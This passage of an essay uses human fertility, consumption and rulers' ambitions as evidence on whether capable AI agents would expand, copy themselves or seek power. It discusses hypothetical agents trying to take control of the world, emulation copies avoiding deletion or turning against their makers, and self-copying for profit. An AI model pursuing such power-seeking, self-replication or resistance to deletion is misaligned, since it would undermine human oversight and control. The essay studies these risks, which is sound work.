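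What parents give up to have a child may still affect how many children they have, even though these policies have had small effects. Most of what a well-paid parent gives up is years of earnings, faster promotion and free time, and a payment of a few thousand dollars makes up for little of that. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Singapore's total fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade, and that its government has committed almost S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood for 2026. This may mean that Singaporeans no longer want children, or that the money is too little to make up for what they give up to have them.

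Birth rates alone cannot separate these possibilities. In the model, a parent with a wage of 10 has 2.3 children. This falls to 1.5 if we reduce the desire for children, g, from 0.25 to 0.15, or if we leave g unchanged and raise the share of time that each child takes from 10% to about 15%. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) describes both kinds of change. Kearney and Levine think that people give parenthood a lower priority and that raising a child has become more demanding. They say that shifting priorities are neither a simple change in preferences nor a direct response to prices.

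Surveys provide some evidence that people have come to want fewer children. In *Falling Fertility*, Fernández, Berniell and Onofri (2026) studied changes over a decade in attitudes and in the number of children people intended to have. A decline in the belief that men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life contributed most to the fall in intended children, especially among less-educated women. Conflict between work and family, which is central to theories about the price of time, contributed only a little.

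The change in China seems to have been even greater. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* cites a study in which the share of young women with no desire for children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023. Some of these women may mean that they do not want children given what children cost today and the opportunities they would have to give up. But if even half of the increase reflects a real loss of interest, the desire for children can weaken in about a decade, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

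There is also evidence that culture can affect births directly. Researchers have linked Brazilian soap operas about small families to lower fertility, and some have found that births rise after statements by the pope. These findings suggest that the number of children people have depends on more than wages and school fees.

### Where wealth no longer predicts small families

*Advances in development reverse fertility declines* (Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, 2009) analysed 143 countries between 1975 and 2005 using the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Fertility fell with development in poor and middle-income countries, but rose with further development in the most developed ones. At the time, this made it seem possible that fertility would recover by itself once countries became rich enough. *Development, fertility and gender equality* (Myrskylä,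 Kohler and Billari, 2011) concluded that gender equality helped to explain the rise.

The recovery did not last. After another decade, in which fertility fell in many rich countries, Gaddy updated the analysis in *A decade of TFR declines suggests no relationship between development and sub-replacement* and found no relationship between development and a rebound. The original result may have described a real but temporary rise, and some of it may have come from women no longer postponing births.

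But the old pattern of lower fertility in richer countries has not returned among rich countries either. Among 13 rich countries sampled in 1980, the poorest, such as Spain and Portugal, had the highest fertility. By 2000, the richer ones had slightly higher fertility. In the United States, women with postgraduate degrees had fewer children than other female graduates in 1980, but more by 2010.

The price of time can explain part of this change. Well-paid parents can hire carers who earn less than they do, so the cost of a child no longer rises with their own wage. If the parent in the model earns 10 and can hire someone for 5 to do all the childcare, the parent will have 4.6 children instead of 2.3, and would have more if their wage rose further. The real effect is much smaller because nobody hands over all the work of being a parent, but rich people with the same desire for children can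 still have small families in one period and larger ones in another.

Fertility has also fallen in countries that never became rich. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that countries started their declines at very different income levels, especially in the late twentieth century, and that later declines were much faster. Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi (2025), in *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition*, accept that richer and better-educated countries tend to have lower fertility, as the classic theories predict. But changes in income and education within a country are poor predictors of how far its fertility falls. The total fertility rate is now higher in Europe than in Thailand, and higher in Tokyo than in Mexico City.

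*Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that wealth does not fully explain the decline in fertility. It fits a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950, separating a component common to all of them from each one's own trend. The common component peaked in 1978, and the separate trends now account for the decline. Of these trends, 219 are falling and none is levelling off. Fertility has recently fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less-educated women.

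The trends may be separate in the statistics, but so many go in the same direction that some cause, or several that tend to occur together, must be acting in most of the world, though at different speeds.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the whole pattern. They think smartphones have sped up the decline more than caused it, and that house prices have an ambiguous effect, since higher prices help owners and hurt renters. This leaves changing preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination than by conviction". They conjecture that modern life itself is responsible, because a society of large organisations and formal qualifications can make it expensive to have a third child and cheap to have none, even where incomes are low.

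Because people can only have whole numbers of children, a few changed decisions can make a large difference to the average. If 100 women have 180 children between them, the average is 1.8. If 20 of those women had two children instead of three, and 15 had none instead of two, the total would fall to 130 and the average to 1.3, although the other 65 women would have as many children as before.

The conjecture covers more countries than Becker's theory, but it is much vaguer. Almost any country where fertility has fallen has also become more modern in some way, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the conjecture. It would be more useful if it predicted which aspects of modern life lower fertility, and by how much.

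Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to settle near one child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. Only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. Within countries, they expect richer and better-educated people to have more children than others. The richest countries may eventually have the highest fertility, though still below replacement. If they are right, the tendency of richer people to have fewer children is temporary rather than a general effect of wealth.

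### Does wealth or intelligence weaken the drive to expand?

Each explanation has different implications for the claim that wealth or intelligence makes agents less inclined to expand.

| Why fertility fell | Implication for reproductive expansion |
|---|---|
| Parents' time became more valuable | Agents make fewer offspring when each one costs them more, even if they want offspring as much as before |
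| Education began to pay better | Agents may prefer a few well-equipped offspring to many poorly equipped ones |
| Fewer children died | Agents need fewer births to get the family they already wanted |
| Contraception improved | Some earlier growth was never what people wanted |
| Norms and other attractions changed | Culture can weaken the desire for offspring, and might strengthen it again |

Only the last row involves a weaker desire for children, and even there wealth is not clearly the cause. Fernández and colleagues found that the largest contributor to lower intended fertility was a declining belief that a fulfilled life requires children, and this decline mattered most among less-educated women. When people receive money that does not raise what they could earn per hour, they tend to have slightly more children. Wealth by itself therefore probably does not reduce the human drive to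 reproduce, though the conditions that usually come with wealth often reduce the number of children people have.

The price explanation is also the least helpful to anyone who wants to generalise from humans to other agents. It applies to agents that must spend years of their own time on each offspring. If t is one-hundredth as large in the model, the parent has a hundred times as many children at every wage, with no change in desire. Even as fertility falls in the model, the parent never stops wanting more consumption, because log(c + b) rises without limit.

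The evidence about intelligence is weaker still. Researchers have measured schooling, which gives people not only knowledge but also qualifications, higher pay, different friends and a later start to family life. Fertility can halve within a generation while people's underlying intelligence changes very little, so a rise in intelligence is an unlikely cause of the decline. Human intelligence produced the contraception and careers that made the decline possible, but people could have used the same abilities to raise more children if they had wanted to.

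## Whether people with fewer children also want fewer resources

In most countries, incomes kept rising as families shrank. Energy use rose too, though in some of the richest countries it has since stopped rising. If the desire for resources had weakened along with the desire for children, incomes and consumption should have levelled off.

### Income and energy as fertility fell

South Korea has had one of the steepest falls in fertility. FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the Republic of Korea* shows that women there had 6.0 children on average in 1960 and 4.5 in 1968. Income per person rose by 60% over those eight years, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the Republic of Korea*. Fertility was still 4.5 in 1971, but Our World in Data's *Fertility Rate* shows it below one by 2023. Meanwhile, energy use per person rose tenfold between 1971 and 2015, from 22 to 227 gigajoules a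 year, according to World Bank figures in IndexMundi's *Korea*. By 2015, South Koreans used more energy per person than the French or the British, and three times the world average, according to the American Geosciences Institute.

The United States became rich earlier. Fertility in high-income countries as a whole was 2.9 in 1960, according to FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for High Income Countries*, and is now well below two, with the American rate at 1.62. The table uses data from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and measures income by gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces.

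| Year | Energy per person (gigajoules) | Income per person (2017 dollars) | Total energy (exajoules) | Total income (trillions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 232 | 16,000 | 35 | 2.5 |
| 1970 | 340 | 26,000 | 70 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 362 | 50,000 | 102 | 14.1 |
| 2025 | 298 | 70,000 | 101 | 23.6 |

Per-person figures can exaggerate how much people want. If parents leave an $800,000 farm to two children instead of eight, each child inherits $400,000 instead of $100,000, even if nobody in the family wants more than before. National totals avoid this problem. Total American income rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2025, while the population slightly more than doubled.

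Rising income is imperfect evidence that people want more, because better technology makes people richer even if they want no more than their parents did. But people can respond to higher pay by working less. American income per person is 4.3 times what it was in 1950. If hourly pay had risen by the same factor, someone content with the average income of 1950 could now earn it in about nine hours a week instead of forty. Few people do this. Employers rarely offer jobs with such short hours, and housing becomes more expensive as other people get richer, but if most people had wanted no more than a 1950 income, working hours would probably have fallen much further.

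Some people choose more leisure over more income by working part-time or retiring early. Sixty-hour working weeks were common in the nineteenth century and are unusual in rich countries today. Well-paid people lose more income for each hour they spend on leisure or childcare instead of work. A surgeon's decision to cut her hours after a pay rise is therefore better evidence of a satisfied desire for money than her decision to have only one child, which may protect her income. But if her hourly pay doubles and she works a quarter less, she still earns 50% more. Most rich societies seem to have similarly taken part of their gains as free time and the rest as income.

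### A formula for fertility and energy

Moses and Brown (2003), in *Allometry of human fertility and energy use*, tried to describe the relationship between energy and births mathematically. Large mammals use more energy than small ones and reproduce more slowly. Their birth rates fall roughly in proportion to the cube root of the energy they use. Moses and Brown, who are biologists, proposed that humans fit the same pattern if we count the energy in fuel and electricity:

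F = c × E^(−1/3)

Here F is fertility, E is energy use per person and c is a constant. An eightfold rise in energy use therefore halves fertility. The average American used about 11,000 watts, roughly a hundred times what a human body needs and as much as a 30-tonne primate would use.

Moses and Brown tested the formula on 98 to 116 countries in each of six periods between 1971 and 1997. The fitted exponents were between −0.33 and −0.37, close to the predicted −1/3, and differences in energy use accounted for an average of 61% of the variation in fertility. In the United States from 1850 to 2000, the exponent was −0.31 for births per thousand people and −0.27 for children per woman.

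They suggest that parents try to give each child what it needs to compete in their society, and that this standard rises with the society's energy use. Parents then have as many children as they can support at that standard. If so, people have fewer children partly because they want more resources for each one. Suppose a woman has six children who each use 500 watts, or 3,000 watts in total. In a society that uses eight times as much energy per person, the formula predicts that a woman would have three children who each use 4,000 watts. Together, those three would use 12,000 watts, four times as much as the six children.

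The correlation is impressive, but several cases do not fit it. Fertility in Cuba fell by about half while energy use stagnated. Moses and Brown left ten oil-producing countries out of their calculations, although including them hardly changed the exponent. India used about 640 watts per person in 2015, and Indian women now have about two children on average. Moses and Brown give a similar energy figure, 600 watts, for pre-industrial societies, where women had 6.5 children on average. Firewood may be counted differently in the two energy figures, but that could hardly explain such a large gap in fertility.

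The formula also fails for recent changes within countries. South Korea's tenfold rise in energy use should have reduced its fertility from 4.5 to about 2.1, but fertility fell much further. American energy use per person has fallen by 18% since 2000, which should have raised fertility by about 7%, but fertility fell. Energy use is therefore unlikely to control family size directly. Moses and Brown explain the exponent by arguing that larger supply networks take longer to deliver energy, but they acknowledge that this is difficult to test.

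### Where energy use stopped rising

The strongest evidence that rich people may want no more resources comes from countries where energy use has levelled off. Ritchie (2021) reports in *A number of countries have decoupled economic growth from energy use* that Sweden's energy use per person barely changed after 1995, although its income grew substantially. Energy use also stayed flat or fell in Britain, Germany, Denmark and Switzerland. In many countries it has levelled off or fallen even counting the energy used to make imported goods, so moving factories abroad does not explain all of the change. Britain's energy use per person may have peaked before the First World War, according to rough estimates in Stochastic Trend's blog post *per capita energy use in uk* (2012).

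Some of these people may have enough of certain things. A family that has heated every room to a comfortable temperature gains nothing by making the house hotter, but it may install better insulation and spend the savings on a holiday. The United States used 70% less energy per dollar of output in 2025 than in 1950, so Americans could consume much more without using more energy.

American energy use also levelled off at a high level, about 300 gigajoules per person, which is four times the 75 gigajoules that Kopparapu and colleagues regard as sufficient for well-being. It may not stay level. According to EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026), national energy use has recently been growing again, partly because of data centres and electric cars. The agency expects electricity demand to grow faster through 2027 than at any time since 2000, mostly because of data centres,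 which a country can build whatever its fertility rate.

Total energy use still depends on population. DeLong and Burger (2015), in *Socio-Economic Instability and the Scaling of Energy Use with Population Size*, found that energy use has on average kept pace with population over long periods. If energy use per person stays level while the population shrinks, total energy use will fall, even if everyone wants to use more.

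### Growth can end while people still want more

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In most theories of economic growth, living standards rise because people discover ideas that everyone can use, such as a better engine or vaccine. Jones asks what happens if the population shrinks and fewer people make discoveries.

In his simplest model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. A constant population would therefore get richer at a steady rate for ever. If the population instead shrinks at a constant rate d, and income per person is growing at a rate g today, income per person approaches a ceiling:

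final income per person = current income per person × e^(g/d)

If both rates are 1% a year, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as they are now. The model also gives total income (income per person multiplied by population) over time. Each column in the table starts at 100.

| Years from now | Population | Income per person | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 37 | 188 | 69 |
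| 200 | 14 | 237 | 32 |
| 300 | 5 | 259 | 13 |

In a second version, ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Income per person then ends up only 60–90% higher than today.

In this outcome, which Jones calls the "Empty Planet", the economy would shrink because there were fewer people, even if each of them wanted more income as strongly as people do today. A civilisation could therefore stop expanding without its members wanting resources any less.

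Even in Jones's theory, this outcome is avoidable. When he lets people choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best policies soon enough can reach sustained growth in both population and living standards, but one that waits too long can become trapped in that outcome. The theory also assumes that only people have ideas. If machines make discoveries too, a smaller population might not slow progress.

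### What rulers did with their power

Most people have to choose between children and money, but a rich ruler can have both. Powerful rulers are therefore better evidence than ordinary families of what people do when cost and law restrain them less.

Some rulers did have a very large number of children. Tradition credits Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727 and kept a large harem, with more than 800. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, had dozens of sons. But most tyrants did not try to have thousands of children, as the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, though without citing historical evidence. A ruler with several hundred concubines could have had 3,000 children in about twenty years, at three births a week, but even Moulay Ismail's traditional total is far lower.

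Other rulers took far more territory than they or their families could use, but had few children. Augustus took control of the Roman world, added Egypt to it, and had one daughter. Hitler conquered much of Europe and had no known children. Large families could also endanger a ruler's power. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had nineteen of his brothers killed to stop them competing for the throne.

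These examples suggest that power and reproduction are separate ambitions, and that the desire for power can continue long after a person has enough to live on. They do not show how common that desire is, because people who do not want power seldom become conquerors. People who inherited a throne as children are a fairer sample, and their ambitions varied greatly. Louis XIV became king of France at four and later spent decades at war to enlarge his kingdom, while Henry VI became king of England as a baby and showed little interest in war or government.

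Even a successful conqueror may eventually be satisfied. Diocletian abdicated as Roman emperor in 305 and retired to a palace on the Adriatic coast. A ruler may also conquer a neighbour only to avoid being conquered, so territorial expansion does not always show a desire for more land.

### Bank robbers and world rulers

Most people never behave like Augustus, and Thorstad thinks few would want to. He attributes this restraint to competing values. His own would stop him from robbing a bank even if he could get away with it. He admits he might bend them occasionally, but says he would not abandon them for a large gain.

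Thorstad imagines escaping punishment, so fear of it cannot explain why someone in his example would refuse to steal a fortune. But the example leaves open whether people would behave differently if much more were at stake. The money would buy a bigger house, but it would not let the thief cure a dying child or end a war. Someone who refused the money might find it harder to refuse the power to do those things.

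Tarsney's work supports this kind of reply. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so. Suppose one option lets an agent do everything that another does, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent whose final goals were drawn at random, as described earlier, would more likely than not choose the first option. If that option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as a general resource such as money might, the agent is almost certain to prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

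Real choices are rarely so simple. A person who becomes president gains an army and loses the chance of a quiet private life. Which kind of power an agent prefers then depends on how easily it is pleased, as an example based on Tarsney's proof shows. There are four possible outcomes, and the agent must choose one of two powers:

| Power | What it does | Value to an agent that likes three of the four outcomes | Value to an agent that likes only one |
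|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost | Makes one outcome 50% likely and each of the others 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Each outcome is worth 1 to an agent that likes it and 0 otherwise. The easily pleased agent chooses the veto, which removes the only outcome it dislikes. The other agent chooses the boost, because it wants one particular outcome. Someone who would be happy in most jobs and most towns is like the easily pleased agent. She has good reason to want savings and insurance against disaster, but much less reason to want an empire.

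An agent with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, would not have to choose between a veto and a boost. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict behaviour best for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such agents will usually be tempted to seek it unless life without it is already very good or the attempt has very serious downsides.

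Suppose someone values absolute power at 1, a quiet life at 0.7 and a failed attempt to seize power at 0. An attempt is worthwhile for her only if the chance of success is above 70%. An ordinary person has practically no chance, so she doesn't try. Her neighbour, who would refuse absolute power even if it were handed to him, doesn't try either, so we can't tell from their behaviour which of them wants power. Even emperors are a poor test, since none of them could prevent old age or be sure of an heir's loyalty.

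If this reply is right, ordinary human behavior, whether restrained or ambitious, is weak evidence about whether an agent that could realistically take control of the world would try to. The prediction that it would try rests instead on treating its goals as randomly drawn, and nobody has shown that the goals of real agents resemble a random draw. An agent might, for example, dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than an attraction to power. But we know a lot about people, and many of them seem to have this dislike.

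### What holds people back

A shop assistant may leave the money in the till because he has all the money he wants, thinks theft is wrong, fears arrest, or can't open the till. He behaves the same way today whichever reason applies, but his reason would make a difference if someone unlocked the till or the police went on strike. To learn which restraint matters for people in general, we need cases where one of them disappeared.

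When poverty receded in South Korea, people used ten times as much energy. Their consumption had been held back mainly by a lack of opportunity rather than a lack of desire. Lack of opportunity may also be what keeps many people from seeking great power, but nobody has tested this by giving a representative group the chance to seek it.

Law clearly restrains some people, since rulers who were not bound by it often took land and wealth that their subjects could not. But people also pass up gains when nobody would catch them, so law cannot be the whole explanation. The competing values that Thorstad describes explain this restraint better, and they also help explain small families.

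Some people retire or work shorter weeks because they already have what they want, and this also explains part of the levelling-off in energy use. It explains much less of what people do with money overall, because average incomes in the United States have quadrupled since 1950 and most people still work for more. Human restraint over resources therefore seems to come mainly from other values, law and lack of opportunity. An agent without those values or any fear of the law could want resources as much as a human does and behave very differently.

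## When children or copies are useful to those who make them

An agent that does not want offspring for their own sake may still have a reason to make some. A farmer may need help with the harvest, and Omohundro's chess program should copy itself if the copies will play more chess. If people behave as instrumental convergence predicts, they will have more children where children help them get other things they want, and fewer where children help less. In rich countries, machines now do most of the farm work and the state supports the old. Part of the fall in fertility could therefore be what the theory predicts.

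### Children as workers and insurance

*On Net Intergenerational Wealth Flows* (Caldwell, 2005) looks back on a theory of this kind, which the demographer John Caldwell first proposed in 1976. Wealth flows are everything of value that passes between parents and children, including money, food, work and the promise of help in an emergency. He argued that there are two kinds of society, apart from those in transition. In one, the net flow runs from children to parents, and parents gain economically by having as many children as possible. In the other, it runs from parents to children, and parents gain by having as few as possible. Fertility falls when a society moves from the first kind to the second.

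Caldwell had worked in remote parts of Ghana and Nigeria, where nobody understood the suggestion that the largest families might be the worst off. Children there needed little besides food. They carried messages, collected firewood and herded animals, and many sons worked for their fathers until they married at about 30. Schooling changed this. In well-off Ghanaian families in the early 1960s, the older children often had little education and the younger ones much more. Parents spent far more on the educated children and got less work from them.

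Some early measurements suggested that children could produce as much as they consumed. In 1977 the demographer Mead Cain calculated that boys in a Bangladeshi village produced more than they consumed from the age of 12, had made up for all their earlier consumption by 15, and had also covered one sister's consumption by 22. Cain later disowned the result, partly because it ignored the long wait before children became productive. Caldwell finds the original calculation more convincing than the retraction.

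The main criticism of the theory is that when researchers measured who supported whom, they found that most support already went from parents to children. Hooper, Gurven and colleagues (2015), in *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, studied the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. About twice a week, they asked families what each person had produced in the previous two days and who had eaten it. The study covered 1,254 people for an average of 14 months. In their thirties, mothers gave their children about 1,000 calories a day more than they got back, not counting breast milk, and fathers gave about 1,700 more. Children consumed more than they produced for most of their first twenty years. Men in their early twenties temporarily gave their parents about 280 calories a day more than they received.

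*Generational economics in a changing world* (Lee and Mason, 2009) describes the same downward flow among hunter-gatherers, where adults of every age produced surplus food for children. *An evolutionary perspective on fertility, intergenerational transfers, and fertility decline* (Lee, 2024) estimates that raising one surviving child to 18 in such societies took about ten years of an adult's food, including food for children who died. *Fertility Theory* (2015) reviews tests of Caldwell's idea and concludes that they have not shown children to be net providers in high-fertility societies. There is better support for the weaker prediction that parents want fewer children when children cost more.

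Caldwell replies that food and labour are only part of what children provide. He discusses isolated Mayan farmers whose women had seven children on average. By 17, sons were producing as much as they consumed, but when they left home at 22 they had produced only 82% of what they had consumed in total. However, a son might also support his parents when they were old or sick, and parents had few other ways to save. In the South Indian villages that Caldwell's team studied in the early 1980s, the only truly destitute women were those with no surviving sons.

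Insurance can be worth buying even if it loses money on average. Suppose raising a child takes 100 units of resources, and the child returns 800 units only if the parent becomes destitute, which has a one in ten chance of happening. The average return is 80 units, but a cautious parent might accept the average loss of 20, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Children could therefore have been useful to their parents even if they returned less than they took to raise. This makes the theory harder to test, because a promise of help can't be measured the way a harvest can. A better test is to see what parents do when someone else provides the insurance.

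### What pensions did to family size

A pension can replace the support an old woman used to get from a grown son. Namibia is a good place to test this because pensions there improved quickly and by different amounts for different people. Under apartheid, the amount depended on a person's ethnic group, and whether it was paid depended on how well the local administration worked. Among Black Namibians outside the capital's region, the pension ranged from 55 to 75 rands a month, and the share of eligible people who received it ranged from 31% to 65%. In 1992 a new law promised every resident over 60 the same pension. From 1996 a private company took cash machines to remote places and identified recipients by fingerprint. The pension rose to 160 rands, three times the poverty line, and by 2001 it reached 95% of those eligible.

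Rossi and Godard (2022), in *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility*, compared groups that gained a lot from the pension reform with groups that gained less, and women young enough to have more children with women who were too old. Suppose fertility falls from six to four in a group that gained a lot, and from five to four in a group that gained little. The extra fall of one child is the estimated effect of the pension, as long as nothing else changed more for one group than for the other.

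Before the reform, women in the groups with poor pensions had more children, mainly because they had more after age 30. The difference disappeared within about a decade. Rossi and Godard estimate that a pension system that covers at least half of old people and pays more than the poverty line reduces fertility by about one child per woman.

Brazil's reform of 1991 had a similar effect. It gave rural workers access to pensions that had mostly gone to people with formal jobs in towns, and more than tripled the value of the pensions they could expect. Danzer and Zyska (2023), in *Pensions and Fertility*, compared women in rural work with women in urban work, whose pensions hardly changed. Soon after the reform, rural women's yearly chance of having a child fell by 8%. It fell by 24% among those aged 30 to 44 and did not clearly change among younger women. Within twenty years, rural women were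 having 1.3 fewer children over their lives. This long-run figure is less certain than the short-run one because much else changed in rural Brazil over those years, though Danzer and Zyska checked for several other causes, including education and child mortality.

Pensions do not lower fertility everywhere. Jäger (2017), in *Bismarck in the Bedroom?*, examined 23 pension reforms between 1870 and 2010, mostly in Europe, and compared birth trends in the ten years before and after each reform. Births changed as expected in some countries, but the reforms had no robust effect on average. Family customs may explain the difference. In rural England, for instance, people had not expected their children to support them since at least the sixteenth century, so a pension had little family support to replace. This explanation is plausible, but Jäger proposed it after seeing the results.

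A pension can even raise fertility if it makes children easier to raise. The e61 Institute (2025) found that Australian women whose mothers were old enough for a pension had 1.56 children on average, compared with 1.47 for women whose mothers were not. Grandmothers who qualified were more likely to look after their grandchildren. This result fits the same general account as the Namibian one, since people had more children when children were easier to raise.

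Usefulness explains only part of human fertility. Women in the African countries with well-developed social pensions have about three children, compared with five or six elsewhere south of the Sahara. If good pensions reduce fertility by one child per woman, they account for between a third and half of that gap. Most women in rich countries still become mothers, though a woman with a secure pension and no farm would have no children if people had them only because they were useful.

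To the extent that fertility fell because children became less useful, its decline is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if offspring were useful to it. The parents in Namibia and Brazil may have wanted security as much as ever but found another way to get it.

### How a copy differs from a child

The economics of reproduction change when offspring are software. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, accurate enough to do the jobs those people could do. Nobody has built one, but most of the reasoning applies to any software agent that people can save and copy.

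| | Human child | Copy of a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About ten years of an adult's food among hunter-gatherers, plus years of the parents' time | Hardware and electricity for as long as it runs |
| Time until useful | Dependent on others for food until about 18 or 20 | Can start work at once with the original's skills |
| Goals | Develops its own | Starts with the original's, but may change |
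| Direction | Parents teach and persuade, with less control as the child grows up | The maker can choose which version to copy and test it beforehand |
| Ending or merging | Parents can do neither | The maker can stop a copy and start a fresh one, but merging copies may be hard |

Even if children and copies brought the same return, the delay would matter. If savings earn 3% a year, someone who spends 100 units on a child today needs 326 back in forty years to do as well as a bank account. A copy that costs the same and repays it within a month needs to return only slightly more than 100. The delay matters less to a villager with no safe way to earn interest, which is one reason children were more attractive as savings in the places Caldwell studied.

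A copy's goals are also more predictable than a child's. An emulation's copies begin with all its loyalties and habits, whereas a daughter raised to take over her parents' shop may want to be a musician. The emulation's owner could also do something parents can't, which is to put thousands of copies through staged situations to learn how they behave, and then use the version that proved most reliable.

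Shulman also describes how an owner could use the power to delete copies. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. The owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than an hour. The owner could also try a different teaching method on each of a million copies, keep the ones that learned most and delete the rest.

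These methods work best if the copies do not mind being deleted. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Emulations of some people might be suitable members because of how those people think about survival. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who expects to survive in that case might regard deletion as losing a day's memories. Others would object strongly, and an emulation of someone who feared death would probably try to avoid deletion.

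Shulman says much less about merging. Two copies can exchange written notes, but that does not give either one the other's skills. Engineers can sometimes average the parameters of neural networks that started as copies of the same network, but nobody has done anything similar with two emulated people. If merging remains difficult, an agent that wants to keep what its copies learn may have to keep the copies running.

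### When another copy is worth making

Suppose an agent wants money for some further purpose and neither likes nor dislikes having copies. Each copy costs 100 units to run. The first copy takes the best job and earns 110, the second takes the next best and earns 109, and so on, so copy n earns 111 − n.

| Copy | Brings in | Costs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 2nd | 109 | 100 | 9 |
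| 10th | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| 11th | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 12th | 99 | 100 | −1 |

The agent gains from each of the first ten copies, breaks even on the eleventh and would lose money on the twelfth. It doesn't make the twelfth because the remaining jobs wouldn't cover the cost, though it still wants money as much as it did before it made the first copy.

If better hardware cuts the cost of running a copy from 100 to 60, the agent will keep making copies until the 51st, which brings in 60. An agent that was simply content with eleven copies would stay at eleven and keep the savings. Both agents have eleven copies while the cost is 100, so a small number of copies is poor evidence that an agent would not make more if the cost fell.

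The example also shows how reproductive and resource expansion could go together for software, even though they often conflict for humans. A copy that earns more than it costs leaves the agent richer, and the agent can spend the profit on hardware for more copies. Even if people regularly have fewer children in order to become richer, we should not expect a software agent to face the same choice.

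So far, each copy has done a different job. If all the copies compete for the same kind of work, each new one reduces what the others earn. Hanson argued in the 1990s that if hardware costs less than emulations can earn, people will keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. Using the same figures, suppose that each of n copies earns 111 − n. If anyone who sees a profit can add a copy, the number will rise to eleven, where each copy earns 100 and makes no profit.

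A group that makes all the copies and pools their earnings would stop sooner. Its total profit is:

profit = n × (111 − n − 100) = n(11 − n)

The copies' combined profit is highest, at 30, when there are five or six of them. A seventh would still earn more than it costs, but it would reduce the others' earnings by more than its own profit. Shulman expects a superorganism with stable shared values to limit its numbers for this kind of reason, because it could keep the profits from an improved emulation only if its members did not copy themselves freely. It could do this without relying on the law to stop unlicensed copying, at least until a rival group began to sell the same work. It would be limiting its numbers to make as much money as possible, though an observer who counted its members might think its aims were modest.

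### Reasons to make fewer copies

Copies are less attractive to an agent that does not receive what they earn. A translator who lives on her own wages would be unwise to make a copy that kept its own income, because it would have all her skills and compete for the same clients. She might still make it if she cared about the copy as she cares about herself, but then its usefulness would not be her only reason.

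A copy may also change its goals as it gains experience. If a copy that turned against its maker would do 1,000 units of damage, a 1% chance of this is an expected loss of 10 units, which cancels the whole gain from the first copy in the example. Shulman proposes replacing copies with fresh ones before their values have time to change. This works for jobs that need little memory, such as checking an invoice, but it works badly for a nurse who has to know her patients, because each replacement would lack what its predecessor had learned. It may not work at all for a crew on its way to another star, because its maker would have no way to replace it.

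Dividing the work and keeping every copy informed become harder as the number of copies grows. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If a chess program overlooks a certain kind of sacrifice, a hundred copies of it will all overlook it, so they are not much use for checking one another's games. A mixed group might do better, but its members would be less certain to share goals.

An agent may also be able to get the work done without making another agent. A person who wants clean dishes can buy a dishwasher, which needs no wages and can't decide to stop working. Brazilian and Namibian parents made a similar substitution when a pension replaced some of the support they would have needed from children. Similarly, a software agent could gain a great deal of energy and matter by building mines, power stations and simple control programs, without copying itself.

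How far tools can replace copies depends on the work. A control program can run a power station if its designers can foresee most of what might go wrong. A machine building a new station on a distant planet would have to deal with many things nobody foresaw and make its own plans. A tool capable of that might need something like goals, and its maker would then have the same reasons as before to worry that those goals would change.

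## Whether an agent that can be satisfied stops expanding

Many couples who could afford a third child stop at two because two are enough for them. An agent that is similarly satisfied with a certain amount of resources might stop seeking more. But it may still want more to protect what it has.

### Linear, diminishing and bounded utility

Let r be the amount of resources an agent has, and U(r) the utility it gets from them. If utility is linear, as in U(r) = r, the millionth unit is worth as much as the first. If utility is diminishing, each unit adds less than the one before, though the total may still grow for ever, as log(1 + r) does. If utility is bounded, the total never passes a certain ceiling. A simple bounded function is:

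U(r) = 1 − e^(−r)

An agent with 5 units has a utility of 0.993 out of a maximum of 1, so unlimited further resources would add less than 0.007. Suppose it could try to gain everything it could ever use, at a 1% risk of losing everything it has. Its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, would be 0.99 × 1, or 0.990. It would refuse, because it already has 0.993. Agents with the other two functions would take the same risk for a small gain.

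| Utility function | Utility at 5 units | Utility at 50 units | Smallest expansion worth a 1% risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: r | 5 | 50 | From 5 to 5.05 |
| Diminishing: log(1 + r) | 1.79 | 3.93 | From 5 to 5.11 |
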